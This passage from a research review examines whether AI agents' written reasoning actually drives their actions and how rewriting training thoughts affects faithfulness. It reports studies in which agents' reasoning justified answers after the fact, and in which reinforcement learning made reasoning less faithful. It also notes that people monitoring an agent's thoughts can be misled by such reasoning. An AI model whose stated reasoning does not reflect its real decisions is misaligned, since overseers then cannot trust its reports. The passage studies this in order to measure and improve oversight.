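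Peng and colleagues compared the two kinds of reasoning more directly in a smaller experiment. On a test of open-ended questions, students scored 45.2 after training on reasoning written without the answer and 44.0 after training on reasoning written with it. When they repeated the comparison with a different teacher and judge, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Writing the reasoning with the answer did some harm in both cases, but much less than the AIME result alone would suggest.

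The order of reasoning and conclusion may matter too. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) moves each conclusion in front of its reasoning to stop other developers from training on the text. It argues that a student model can't easily produce the right conclusion before it has worked through the problem. A thought that states an action and then justifies it has the same order, so a developer who rewrites thoughts this way could accidentally make useful training data worse.

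### Whether changing a thought changes the action

A thought is faithful if it reflects how the agent chose its action. The direct test is to change the thought and see whether the action changes. In an example from *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" in a driving model's reasoning should make the planned path turn right. In the flight run, a tester could change the thought in step 8 from a credit to a refund. If the agent still issued the credit, it would be ignoring the thought.

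*Project Ariadne* (2026) applies this kind of test to agents. In one case, it forced an agent to start from the premise that humans have not caused climate change. The agent's final answer was almost identical to its original one, with a similarity score of 0.97. The paper concludes that the reasoning justified the answer after the fact. Longer reasoning was no more faithful, and on general knowledge questions, answers changed less when the reasoning was longer. However, a well-informed agent has good reason to reject a false premise, so changing a neutral detail, such as which of two valid tools to use, would give a clearer result.

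*RFEval* (2026) compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, MiMo and Olmo 3, after different kinds of training, and found that reinforcement learning sometimes made their reasoning less faithful. A model's accuracy did not indicate whether its reasoning was faithful, since either could occur without the other. The models were tested on answering questions, not on acting as agents.

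One of OpenCUA's agents completed 18.5% of OSWorld tasks when it wrote a thought before each action and 16.9% when it went straight to the action, so most of its success evidently didn't depend on writing the thought. The thoughts may mostly have justified choices the agent would have made anyway, but training on thoughts may also have improved the choices it makes without them.

None of these studies compares how faithful an agent's thoughts are before and after training on rewritten thoughts. This gap matters for oversight because people who monitor an agent by reading its thoughts can be misled if those thoughts don't influence its actions.

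### What the studies measured in agents

| Effect | Evidence from agents | Evidence from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | OpenCUA's reflective thoughts; the removed and shortened thoughts of Lù and Reddy | Damaged mathematics solutions; Mindora |
| Length | WebClipper's shorter runs, which come mainly from deleting steps | Self-rewriting; Mindora |
| Recovery from error | Error rates of the satellite-data agents; single cases from OpenCUA | No separate measurement |
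| Faithfulness | Changed premises in *Project Ariadne*, without a comparison of training data | *RFEval* |

One experiment could fill the gaps in the last two rows. A developer would train two copies of an agent on the same actions, one with thoughts written without knowledge of the action, as *UI-TARS* proposes, and the other with thoughts written to fit it. The developer would then measure recovery by planting the same mistakes in both agents' runs, and faithfulness by editing their thoughts just before they act.
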